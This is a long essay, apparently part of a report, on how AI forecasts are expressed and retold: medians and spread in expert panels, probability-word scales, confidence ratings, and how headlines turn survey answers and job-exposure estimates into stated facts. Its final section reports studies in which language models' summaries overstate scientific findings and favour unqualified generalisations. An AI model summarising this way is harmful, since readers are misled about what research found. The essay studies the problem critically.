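The median avoids these problems but doesn't show how likely the milestone is in the near future. Another forecaster with the same median, late 2030, might give 2027 a 2% chance instead of 16%. If preparing for 2027 is worthwhile whenever the chance is above 10%, the two forecasters should give opposite advice, but a reader who saw only their medians would think they agreed.

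Giving a second point alongside the median solves most of this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* does this for the year in which at least three companies with no more than five full-time employees first report valuations of $10 billion each. The median expert gave this a 5% chance by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2032. The 50% point was 2033 for superforecasters and 2031 for the public, but both groups also gave a 5% chance by the end of 2027. The 5% figures show that the groups agree about the near future, which the medians alone would not show.

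### What a single number can hide

Even a full distribution doesn't show where the uncertainty comes from. One forecaster may be unsure, or several may each be fairly sure of different answers. A model may produce a wide range of results, and the model itself may also be wrong.

Murphy and colleagues measured how much of the variation in LEAP's expert forecasts came from individual doubt and how much from disagreement. The team fitted a probability distribution to each panellist's low, middle and high values, combined the distributions into one for the whole panel, and split up its variance, a measure of spread:

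total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means.

Across all the questions with such values, individual doubt accounted for 49% of the variation and disagreement for 51%.

The split affects how an official could reduce the uncertainty. If one expert expects AI to assist 10% of work hours and another expects 30%, each with a standard deviation of five points, the total variance is 25 + 100 = 125, and disagreement accounts for 80% of it. The official could learn a lot by finding out which expert has the better argument. If both experts instead expected 20%, each with a standard deviation of about 11 points, the total variance would still be about 125, but none of it would come from disagreement. The official would then have to look for new evidence, because neither expert claims to know.

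LEAP's actual question about work hours shows how easily a report can mix these up. At least three ranges could go with its median forecast of 18% for 2030:

| Range | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 9% to 30% | The middle half of the experts' median forecasts, so only their disagreement |
| 9% to 28% | The median low value and the median high value, so roughly one expert's own doubt |
| 7.3% to 34.6% | The middle half of the combined distribution, which includes both |

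The headline "Experts expect 9% to 30%" would wrongly suggest that the experts agreed on that range. About half of them had a median of 9% or lower, or 30% or higher, and the range doesn't show how unsure each of them was.

Disagreement on this question also grew faster than individual doubt between the forecasts for 2025 and 2030. The standard deviation of the combined distribution rose from 5.7 points to 22, while the share of the variance due to individual doubt fell from 65% to 53%. This implies that disagreement grew from about 3 points to 15, and individual doubt from about 5 to 16.

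These figures depend on the shape of the curve the team fitted to each person's answers, especially at the extremes, where the three values provide little information. Murphy and colleagues also warn that the combined distribution isn't necessarily the most accurate forecast, since mixing well-calibrated forecasts in this way can produce a badly calibrated one. The combined distribution describes what the panel believed, and a reader who wants the best single forecast may need to combine the answers differently.

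### A model's answer and its author's answer

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) separates a model's output from what the forecasters believe "all things considered". In April 2025, two versions of the group's model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, an AI better at programming than the best engineers at AI companies. Eli Lifland's own median was 2030, because he thought the model might be flawed or leave out important factors, and because he thought other methods pointed to later dates.

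Running the model more times could not have revealed this doubt, because every run uses the same structure. A forecaster has to add it by judgement. Suppose that a model gives a 50% chance by 2028, and that its author thinks there is a 60% chance that the model is roughly right. If it is wrong, the author would give only 20%. The overall forecast is then

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38.

The model's median is 2028, but the author's must be later.

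Such adjustments don't always lead to later dates. Lifland's forecast for the Automated Coder was later than the model's, but his forecast for Top-Expert-Dominating AI, meaning AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, was earlier. In January 2026 he put the latter at January 2035, a year and a half before the model's date, because the model left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy.

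A model can also have two "median" dates. One is the middle result of thousands of runs with different inputs. The other is the result of a single run with every input set to its median. The AI Futures Project says that the two sometimes differ significantly. For example, suppose that a milestone needs both enough chips and enough data, and that each independently has a 50% chance of being ready by 2030. With both inputs at their medians, the model gives 2030. But the chance that both are ready by then is only 25%, so the true median is later.

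Climate scientists have faced the same problem for longer. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews climate research for governments. Its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) warns that experts tend to underestimate the uncertainty that comes from not fully understanding how a system works. Groups also tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, so the note suggests that each author write down a personal assessment before the discussion starts. A team that forecasts AI could easily do the same and publish the individual numbers, as the AI Futures Project does.

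### Words for odds

Most statements about AI's future use words such as "likely" or "could" instead of numbers. People can understand such words very differently, as US intelligence analysts found in 1951. They wrote in an official estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped write the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the chairman of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds this meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which was much higher than the chairman had understood. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

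Kent and a colleague drew up a table that tied five phrases to numbers. They dropped an earlier version with 11 phrases because the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. Official bodies have since published longer scales. One is in *Analytic Standards* (2015), or directive ICD 203, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Another is the "probability yardstick" in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

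| Kent | United States | United Kingdom | IPCC, from 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly not: 2–12% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Probably not: 20–40% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Chances about even: 40–60% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40% to under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
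| Probable: 63–87% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
| | Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain: 87–99% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% to under 100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

Anyone who uses a word from one of these scales has to name the scale. The 42% chance that the invented forecaster above gave the milestone by the end of 2029 is "unlikely" on the US intelligence scale, a "realistic possibility" on the UK one and "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's. The 60% chance by the end of 2031 is "likely" on both intelligence scales but not on the IPCC's.

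The British scale leaves gaps between its ranges and has no term for exactly 50%, which is the chance that an event will happen by its median forecast date. The IPCC's ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 99% chance still counts as "likely". An earlier IPCC page, *Communication of uncertainty in the Working Group II Fourth Assessment*, limited "likely" to between 66% and 90%.

Kent also wanted to keep "possible", "could" and "may" for events that are neither certain nor impossible and whose odds the author can't estimate. Under this rule, "AI could automate most research by 2030" gives no odds, although many readers will take it as a prediction. Kent hoped "we expect" would come to mean "probably", or around 75%. Anthropic's "we expect" about powerful AI would then be a much stronger claim than the 50% Redwood Research assumed. But nobody outside the intelligence agencies has agreed to Kent's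 definitions, so we can't tell from the phrase what odds Anthropic meant.

Probability words also do not show whether a statement is a forecast or an estimate of the past. The IPCC has used "very likely" both for a forecast, that heat waves will become more frequent, and for an estimate about the past, that the northern hemisphere was warmer in the late 20th century than in any other 50-year period of the last 500 years.

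### Likelihood and confidence

Intelligence agencies and the IPCC rate both how likely an event is and how good the basis for that judgement is. They call the second "confidence". A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and further study won't change that number. A forecaster who knows nothing about a start-up might also give it a 50% chance of surviving for five years, but an hour with its accounts could change that to 10% or 90%. Somebody who has to decide today can treat the two probabilities alike, but if the decision can wait, they should find out more about the start-up first.

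In the British system, analysts rate confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the sources, the quality of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. The IPCC bases its confidence ratings on the strength of the evidence and how far experts agree.

ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The reason is easy to see in an invented example: "We have low confidence that AI will automate research by 2028." This might mean that the authors think it improbable, or that they have little evidence either way. Two sentences remove the ambiguity:

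> AI will probably not automate research by 2028; we put the chance that it will at about 20%. We have low confidence in this figure because it relies on one company's internal data.

In practice, separating likelihood from confidence hasn't worked very well. In a 2019 paper released in 2024, the National Intelligence University reported that US agencies disagreed about what confidence levels should measure, that readers found them confusing, and that analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. It also said that likelihood and confidence are not fully independent. It makes no sense to say with low confidence that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow, because near certainty requires strong evidence.

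The IPCC has also changed what it means by "high confidence". Its Fourth Assessment defined the phrase as about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, but its 2010 guidance says that readers should not interpret confidence as a probability. A reader who compares the Fourth Assessment with a later report that follows the guidance may wrongly assume that the phrase means the same in both.

Sources also disagree about what to do when confidence is low. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell IPCC authors to give a probability for an event only if their confidence is high or very high. Where scientists understand a process poorly, authors should describe the evidence and the level of agreement instead. Under that rule, an entry for the arrival of AGI might be "limited evidence, low agreement", with no date. ODNI, by contrast, tells its analysts not to avoid a difficult judgement just to reduce the risk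 of being wrong.

For AI, the second approach seems better, as long as the forecaster also says that confidence is low. Governments have to decide about safety rules and power stations before the evidence becomes robust, and an official without an expert's number will have to make one up. But the IPCC's caution does apply to the common habit of saying "50–50" because nothing comes to mind. Its guidance says that authors should not use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge.

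### How readers understand the words

A published scale helps only if people use it. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether they do with 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community. The volunteers read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and, for each one, gave their best guess at the probability its authors meant, plus the lowest and highest values they thought were possible meanings.

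One group got no explanation of the terms, and another could click a button at any time to open the IPCC's table. Two more groups saw a range of numbers next to each term. The table below shows how many people in the first two groups gave a range entirely inside the official one.

| Term | Official meaning | Correct without the table | Correct with the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 3.1% | 6.0% |
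| Likely | Above 66% | 7.7% | 16.4% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 9.2% | 23.9% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 4.6% | 7.5% |

This is a strict test, and for three of the four terms, most of the other answers overlapped with the official range. Some of the sentences were also hard to read. One said it was "very unlikely" that heat waves would *not* become more frequent, and a reader who missed the double negative would have given a number at the wrong end of the scale. But readers did just as badly on the sentences with "very likely", which had no such problem. Only 6% got that term right, even with the official table one click away.

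*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people interpreted the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority read "very likely" as around 70%.

Carelessness alone would cause some of this pull towards the middle. When the right answer is 95%, a mistake can be 40 points too low but only 5 points too high, so the average will be too low. But carelessness can't be the whole explanation if most people choose a number near 70%.

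The researchers randomly assigned people to one of two formats that gave the same information. One group saw the sentences with the IPCC's translation table alongside, and the other saw the numbers in the sentence itself, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Putting the numbers in the sentence brought people's answers closer to the official meanings, helped them tell the terms apart and made the answers more similar across languages. For the most extreme terms, it doubled the rate of correct readings.

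Budescu also argues that the official ranges are part of the problem. He and other colleagues asked people what the terms meant in daily life and worked out new ranges from the American answers. When they tested these ranges on the Australian and British samples, about 40% of the answers were consistent with them, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Most answers were still inconsistent with the new ranges, so better definitions can't replace numbers. Budescu recommends that authors give a numerical range every time they use one of the terms.

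None of these experiments used sentences about AI, but there is little reason to think people understand "likely" better when the subject is AI. They may understand it worse when the event is frightening. Mastrandrea and colleagues cite evidence that readers adjust the meaning of a probability word to the seriousness of the outcome, so they may take "unlikely" to mean one probability for a missed test score and another for a catastrophe. Wording matters even with numbers, because a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving. The IPCC guidance suggests giving both the chance that an event will happen and the chance that it won't. For the invented forecast, that means writing that the milestone has a 16% chance of arriving in 2027 and an 84% chance of not arriving that year.

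### The charge of false precision

Many forecasters avoid numbers because they fear seeming to know more than they do. The British government says it uses words because most intelligence judgements don't come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% might look too exact. In the 1950s or early 1960s, one of Kent's colleagues similarly accused him of giving language a "bogus precision".

Kent replied that phrases such as "may well" and "distinctly possible" also convey odds, but let the writer avoid committing to them. In the Yugoslavia estimate, board members who thought the chance of an attack was 20% and members who thought it was 80% had signed the same sentence. If preparing for the attack had been worthwhile only above a 50% chance, the estimate would have supported both preparing and not preparing. The vague wording hid the disagreement without making anyone's guess more modest,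 and readers had to guess what odds the board members had in mind. A vague phrase is also much harder to score once the outcome is known.

The objection is right about digits, because a forecaster who writes "16%" suggests they can tell 16% from 15%, which hardly anyone can do for a new kind of event. "About 15%" would be more honest. A range can also help if the author explains it. "About 15%, though one good study could move me to 5% or 30%" gives readers a number to act on and shows how firmly the forecaster holds it. On its own, "between 5% and 30%" could describe the same uncertainty or a disagreement between two colleagues.

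One risk of using numbers is that, unlike words, they are easy to copy without the text around them. Kent's office once had to produce tables of how another country might divide its future nuclear material among weapons it had not yet built. Its staff surrounded the tables with warnings but worried that somebody would separate the two, so they printed in red across the tables themselves that the figures were based on assumptions and that nobody should use them without the full warning.

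## How do forecasts come to be reported as facts?

Few publishers print a warning across their own numbers, as Kent's office did, so most forecasts spread without one. A restatement is a later wording of a forecast in a headline, summary or citation. Changing a word or two in a restatement is often enough to make the forecast sound like a fact, and writers keep making the same few changes.

The table below gives an example of each. Some of the originals are estimates by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne and the bank Goldman Sachs of how many jobs machines could do. Three of the restatements are headlines from Forbes, Big Think and VentureBeat. Two more come from Tegmark's *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023) and Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*. The rest come from The Information and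 a blog post by the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Change | Original | Restatement |
|---|---|---|
| "Could" becomes "will" | Goldman Sachs: AI "could expose" the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation | Forbes: 300 million jobs "will be lost or degraded" |
| Exposure becomes job loss | Frey and Osborne: 47% of US employment is "at risk" | Big Think: 47% of jobs will vanish |
| A condition vanishes | 2023 survey: a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 if science continues without major disruption | VentureBeat: a 50% chance that AI beats humans at all tasks in 20 years |
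| Respondents become researchers | 2022 survey: 48% of respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10% chance | Tegmark: half of AI researchers give human extinction at least a 10% chance |
| An opinion becomes a measurement | 2023 survey: the median respondent gave extinction or similarly severe disempowerment a 5% chance | Gizmodo: a survey "says there's a 5% chance" that AI will wipe out humanity |
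| A goal becomes an expectation | OpenAI: a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028 | The Information: a "very specific prediction" |
| A summary outruns its report | LEAP report: superforecasters expect AI to pass a forecasting benchmark by 2028, but forecasters disagree about what that would mean | Blog post: superforecasters are "the most bullish group" |

VentureBeat kept the condition in the article itself, so only people who stopped at the headline would have missed it. The change in the Gizmodo article is harder to spot. Grace and colleagues found that the median respondent answered 5%, which is a finding about opinions. "There's a 5% chance" sounds just as well established, but it is a claim about what will happen to humanity. If the respondents had answered 1% instead, the danger itself would have been no smaller. Gizmodo did quote the survey team's warning that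 such predictions are not "a reliable guide to objective truth", but only after presenting the 5% chance as a finding.

A verb can also make a forecast sound like a fact. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, and presented this as a personal view, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) said that AI researchers had "publicly acknowledged that there's a non-zero chance" of extinction. People acknowledge facts, so readers will probably assume that this chance had been established. "Estimated" would have been more accurate. In Axios' defence, hardly anyone could deny a claim as weak as "non-zero".

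### "Half of AI researchers believe"

The best-documented case began with a survey that AI Impacts ran in the summer of 2022. The team wrote to about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. It received 738 responses, some of them partial, which is a 17% response rate (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022).

The figure that became famous comes from a question in which respondents estimated the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, so at least half of those who answered gave 10% or more.

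The survey had two similar questions with lower medians. In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, Sundin disputes the claim and gives the number of people who answered each question.

| What the question was about | Answers | Median |
|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as extinction, assuming that HLMI exists at some point | 559 | 5% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by future AI advances | 149 | 5% |
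| Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by human inability to control AI | 162 | 10% |

The last outcome in the table can't be more likely than the one above it, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Yet the median estimate for the last outcome was twice as high. AI Impacts suggests that this may be noise, because different people answered the two questions, or that a more specific story may have felt more likely. Anyone who quotes only the 10% is quoting the highest median, which came from the narrowest question.

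In March 2023, Harari, Harris and Raskin reported the result in the New York Times, in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*. They asked whether you would board an aeroplane if half the engineers who built it gave it a 10% chance of crashing. They then described a survey of "over 700 top academics and researchers" behind the leading AI companies, half of whom had put the risk at 10% or more. Harris also used the claim in a popular talk. Sundin quotes the version on Harris's website, which was that "half of AI researchers believe" there is at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct because they can't control AI. In April, the physicist Max Tegmark made the claim twice in an essay for Time, and Futurism repeated it in his words.

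Each version dropped or changed different details. Harari and colleagues kept the phrase "those surveyed" and mentioned disempowerment, but they attributed the answers of 162 people to a group of more than 700. They also described researchers who had published at two conferences as the leading people at AI companies. Harris's website kept the part about control but dropped disempowerment. Tegmark dropped both control and disempowerment, and did not mention that most of the people contacted had not replied. AI Impacts may have encouraged this by calling its summary *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, although the text refers to respondents.

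The aeroplane comparison also implied a time limit that the survey didn't have. A flight is over within hours, but the 2022 questions covered extinction at any time in the future. A 10% chance over that whole period is still alarming, but it is less urgent than a 10% chance this afternoon. The missing time limit matters more now because a reader could easily confuse the survey's 10% with Hubinger's, which covers only the next ten years.

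### Which criticisms stand

Sundin objected in May 2023 that only 162 of the 4,271 people contacted had answered the question, a response rate he gave as 4%. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied to this and other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025, mostly using figures from the larger 2023 survey.

Her answer to the 4% is convincing. To fit in more questions, the team showed most of them to only a random subset of respondents, so Sundin's figure counts people as having declined a question they never saw. In 2023, an average of 96% of those who saw a question answered it. A random group of 162 is also large enough to be useful. If 81 of them gave at least 10%, the share among everyone willing to respond was probably between 42% and 58%.

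The number of people who ignored the survey is a bigger problem. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, with about 10% expected for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. By that standard, the 15% response to about 20,000 invitations in 2023 looks good. The 17% response in 2022 looks less impressive because that list was much shorter. But a typical response rate doesn't show that the people who replied hold the same views as those who didn't. Suppose that 48% of the 17% who replied gave at least a 10% chance. The share among everyone contacted could then be anywhere from 8%, if none of the others would have done so, to 91%, if all of them would have. Narrowing that range requires an argument about who replied.

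As Grace argues, people who already feared AI are unlikely to have produced the survey's median of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so worried researchers had little reason to be especially keen to respond. The survey also asked how much thought people had given to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and only about 10% said it was a particular interest of theirs. Those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little" gave the same 5% median as the whole group.

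This reply shows that worried specialists didn't drive the result, but it does so by showing that people who had hardly considered the question gave the same answer. Readers of "half of AI researchers believe" probably imagine experts reporting a conclusion from their work, yet some of these respondents couldn't remember ever having thought about the subject. Grace herself calls the forecasts rough estimates that should prompt more careful analysis.

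Other researchers criticised the 2023 survey's questions and sample. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says he declined to take part because some questions told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would eventually exist, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions mentioned extinction without saying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell of the company Hugging Face pointed out that the team had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

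Dietterich's point about the assumption is valid only for the general question about HLMI, because the questions about extinction or disempowerment didn't ask people to make that assumption. Van Erven is right too that without a stated mechanism, nobody can tell what a respondent's 5% refers to. Grace admits that the answers also don't separate literal extinction from disempowerment, and there is some evidence that most of the concern was about outcomes other than extinction. A writer who shortens the question to "human extinction" may therefore be reporting a forecast that many respondents didn't make.

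People also may not mean 5% when they write it. In an earlier study, a group gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower when the researchers asked for answers in the form "1 in X" and first showed them examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. Grace replies that this has happened only once, as far as she knows, and that it's hard to believe everyone who wrote 10% or 50% also meant something minuscule. That seems right, but an estimate that can change so much with how the question is asked shouldn't appear in a headline as a measured risk.

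A later survey suggests that "half" was near the top of the plausible range. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording. The 2022 result could have appeared in the newspapers like this:

In a 2022 survey, 17% of the authors contacted replied, and 162 people answered a question about losing control of AI. Half of them gave at least a 10% chance that losing control of AI would one day cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power.

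An editor would probably want to shorten this, and should cut the numbers before cutting the words "replied" and "loss of power". A version such as "Many AI researchers who answered a survey saw a real risk of catastrophe" is vague but true.

Sundin also showed how easily the same survey could support the opposite headline. His mock version was that AI researchers see a 50% chance of paradise. On the general question, 110 people gave an extremely good outcome at least a 50% chance, while 50 people gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 50% chance.

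### From jobs at risk to jobs lost

Most forecasts about work start as estimates of what machines could do, so they change differently. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, asked machine-learning researchers which of 70 occupations machines could take over. They trained a statistical model on the answers and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. They classed occupations with a probability above 70% as high risk, and these employed about 47% of US workers.

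The 47% is therefore neither a probability nor a predicted share of lost jobs. A higher cutoff would have produced a smaller number from the same model. Frey and Osborne wrote that these jobs could be automated "perhaps over the next decade or two", and said that they were not trying to estimate how many would be. They also left out wages, prices and regulation, which affect whether a company buys a machine. When Big Think retold the study in 2016, it said the jobs would vanish within 25 years.

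Testing the original forecast takes different evidence from testing the restatement. US employers had about 20 million more people on their payrolls in 2023 than in 2013, which is evidence against the restatement that nearly half of jobs were about to disappear. Payroll figures are almost no help in testing the original, because that requires checking whether machines can do the work of the listed occupations, even if employers don't use them. A critic who cites high employment as proof that Frey and Osborne were wrong has mistaken the restatement for their forecast.

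Goldman Sachs's *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, published in March 2023, estimated that about two-thirds of current jobs in the United States and Europe were exposed to some automation by AI, and that generative AI could replace up to a quarter of current work. Extending these estimates to the world gave the "equivalent" of 300 million full-time jobs.

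It is easy to leave that word out. If AI can do a quarter of each of four accountants' work, that adds up to one full-time job. The firm might dismiss one accountant, or keep all four and take on more clients. Goldman Sachs expected AI to complement most of the exposed jobs rather than replace them, and it gave no year by which the 300 million would be affected. Forbes's "lost or degraded" is a bit more careful than "lost", but readers could not tell how many jobs would be lost and how many degraded.

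In a May 2025 interview, Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, or between May 2026 and May 2030. He gave no probability. Dropping "entry-level" would greatly enlarge the forecast, and replacing "could" with "will" would turn a warning into a prediction.

US unemployment has not reached 10% in 2026. This rules out only the earliest version of the forecast, because more than three years of the window remain. Employment statistics are also a poor test of the claim about entry-level jobs. Official US figures classify jobs mainly by occupation, not career stage, so a law firm could replace junior lawyers with senior ones without changing the number of lawyers. Researchers can use workers' ages as a stand-in, but a fall in hiring of young graduates might also come from high interest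 rates or earlier overhiring.

The claims "the white-collar collapse has begun" and "the predicted collapse never came" would both go beyond the evidence of 2026. A stronger test would compare occupations whose work AI can do with similar ones whose work it can't, among workers of the same age, and check whether employers that adopted AI cut junior hiring more than those that didn't.

### When the forecasters' own summary goes too far

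Some errors of this kind begin in the original report rather than in news coverage. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct a "23% chance" in the summary of its first LEAP report, and a second dispute followed in February 2026 over the report on the panel's fifth wave of questions.

One question was about ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares the accuracy of AI forecasts with a standard set by superforecasters in 2024. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat that standard by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2033. In a blog post, the institute summed this up by calling superforecasters "the most bullish group on automated forecasting progress".

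Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects to the word "bullish". In the report's own summary, a further passage explains that forecasters disagreed about what the milestone would signify, and the blog post left it out. Many of the superforecasters who gave an early date also argued that beating the benchmark would not mean much. They gave several reasons:

- The human standard comes from a single exercise in 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions. ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty, but the adjustment adds uncertainty.
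- Many questions are about weather, sport and financial prices, where quick access to data helps more than judgement does.
- The benchmark tests several AI systems every two weeks, so one of them may eventually pass by luck.

If each of 50 independent attempts had a 2% chance of passing the test by luck, the chance of at least one lucky pass would be 64%. A forecaster could therefore expect an early date without thinking that AI would soon forecast better than people do. One superforecaster, however, wrote that beating the benchmark was a much higher bar than being competitive, and expected the last bit of improvement to be "brutally hard".

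The complaint is about half right. The institute's best defence is that the date was correct and that the blog post said, one sentence earlier, that people debated the achievement's significance. But the post gave no reasons for the debate, and "bullish" describes an attitude that many of these forecasters didn't have. "Superforecasters gave the earliest date" would have been as short and reported only their answers.

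Good Judgment also has an interest in the matter, because it sells forecasts made by superforecasters. Its own summary has a similar weakness. In it, Good Judgment says that superforecasters were "almost 50% more accurate" than the nearest AI system on one type of question, with scores of 0.40 and 0.59, where lower is better. The AI's score was 48% higher, but Good Judgment could equally have said that the superforecasters' score was 32% lower, which sounds like a smaller lead. Both percentages describe the leaderboard in early 2026.

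### Press releases

Research on health news suggests that the summary issued by the source matters a great deal. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011 with the research papers behind them and the 668 news stories that resulted.

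When a study had found only a correlation, the researchers rated how strongly the paper, press release and news story each stated the main claim. "Drinking wine might increase cancer risk" is weaker than "can increase", which is weaker than "increases". A press release or news story counted as exaggerated if its claim was stronger than the paper's. The researchers also looked for advice that went beyond the paper, and for conclusions about people drawn from research on animals, cells or simulations.

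| Type of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News with it, if the press release had it | News with it, if the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause inferred from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people from non-human studies | 36% | 86% | 10% |

When press releases exaggerated causal claims, 81% of news stories did too, compared with 18% when the press releases didn't exaggerate. The odds of exaggeration (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) were therefore about 20 times higher, at about 4.3 to 1 rather than 0.2 to 1. The odds were 6.5 times higher for advice and 56 times higher for non-human studies.

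Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study with 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015. The result for causal claims was nearly identical, with 82% of stories exaggerating when the press release did and 16% when it didn't. The link also held for non-human studies, at 72% against 9%, but it disappeared for advice. Bratton and colleagues think their definition of exaggerated advice may explain this. If a paper linked chocolate to better health and a journalist added a warning not to eat too much of it, they counted the warning as exaggerated.

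These studies can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news. A scientist who overstates a result to the press office may do the same in interviews, so a more careful press release wouldn't necessarily produce more careful news. Press releases do seem able to improve. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that 28% of press releases on correlational studies overstated the evidence for causation in 2014, compared with 13% in 2015, after the first study was widely publicized. But the margins of error overlap, and other things may have changed between those years.

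A press office might exaggerate to get more coverage, but neither British study found clear evidence that exaggeration helps. In the 2011 sample, 57% of press releases with exaggerated causal claims led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. According to Bratton and colleagues, however, a Dutch study of 129 press releases found that exaggerated ones were 1.5 times as likely to make the news.

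None of this research covered forecasts about AI, but the steps are similar. A research group summarizes its report in a blog post, a journalist works from the blog post, and other writers cite the journalist. If each of these three retellings has an 80% chance of keeping a condition from the version before it, about half of the final versions will still include it.

### Summaries written by AI

Many people now read a summary by a language model instead of the report or the news story. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested ten models on 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals. They collected 4,900 summaries and looked for three changes, which they counted as broader conclusions:

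- A claim about a specific group becomes a claim about a whole category.
- A result in the past tense moves into the present tense.
- A description becomes a recommendation.

One trial, for example, found that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The model LLaMA 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, leaving out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks. A survey forecast can lose its respondents and its date in the same way, when "respondents in 2023 gave a median of 2047" becomes "AI researchers expect".

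Peters and Chin-Yee also compared machine summaries of the full articles with summaries that medical experts had written for a professional newsletter. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the machine summaries, with a 95% interval from 3.06 to 7.70. Their paper is about overstatement, but its abstract describes this result as "nearly five times more likely", which many readers will wrongly take to mean five times as often. If 40% of human summaries contained a broad conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 76% of machine summaries did, slightly less than twice as many.

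The models differed widely in how many of their summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion (see the table). Twenty percent of the abstracts themselves contained one.

| Model | After a simple request | After a request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made most of the models worse, and across the models it roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly in breadth from the original abstracts. Making the models' output less random reduced the problem. The test is strict, since "is associated with" counts as broader than "was associated with", and many readers would hardly notice the difference. It also measured how broad a claim was, not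 how certain it sounded, so a summary could keep the word "may" and still fail.

These models are all old now, and nobody has directly repeated the test on the frontier models of late 2026, but newer models still have related faults. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that language models rated unqualified scientific generalisations more highly than both laypeople and experts did. ChatGPT-5's responses favoured such statements for reporting science, whereas people clearly disliked them.

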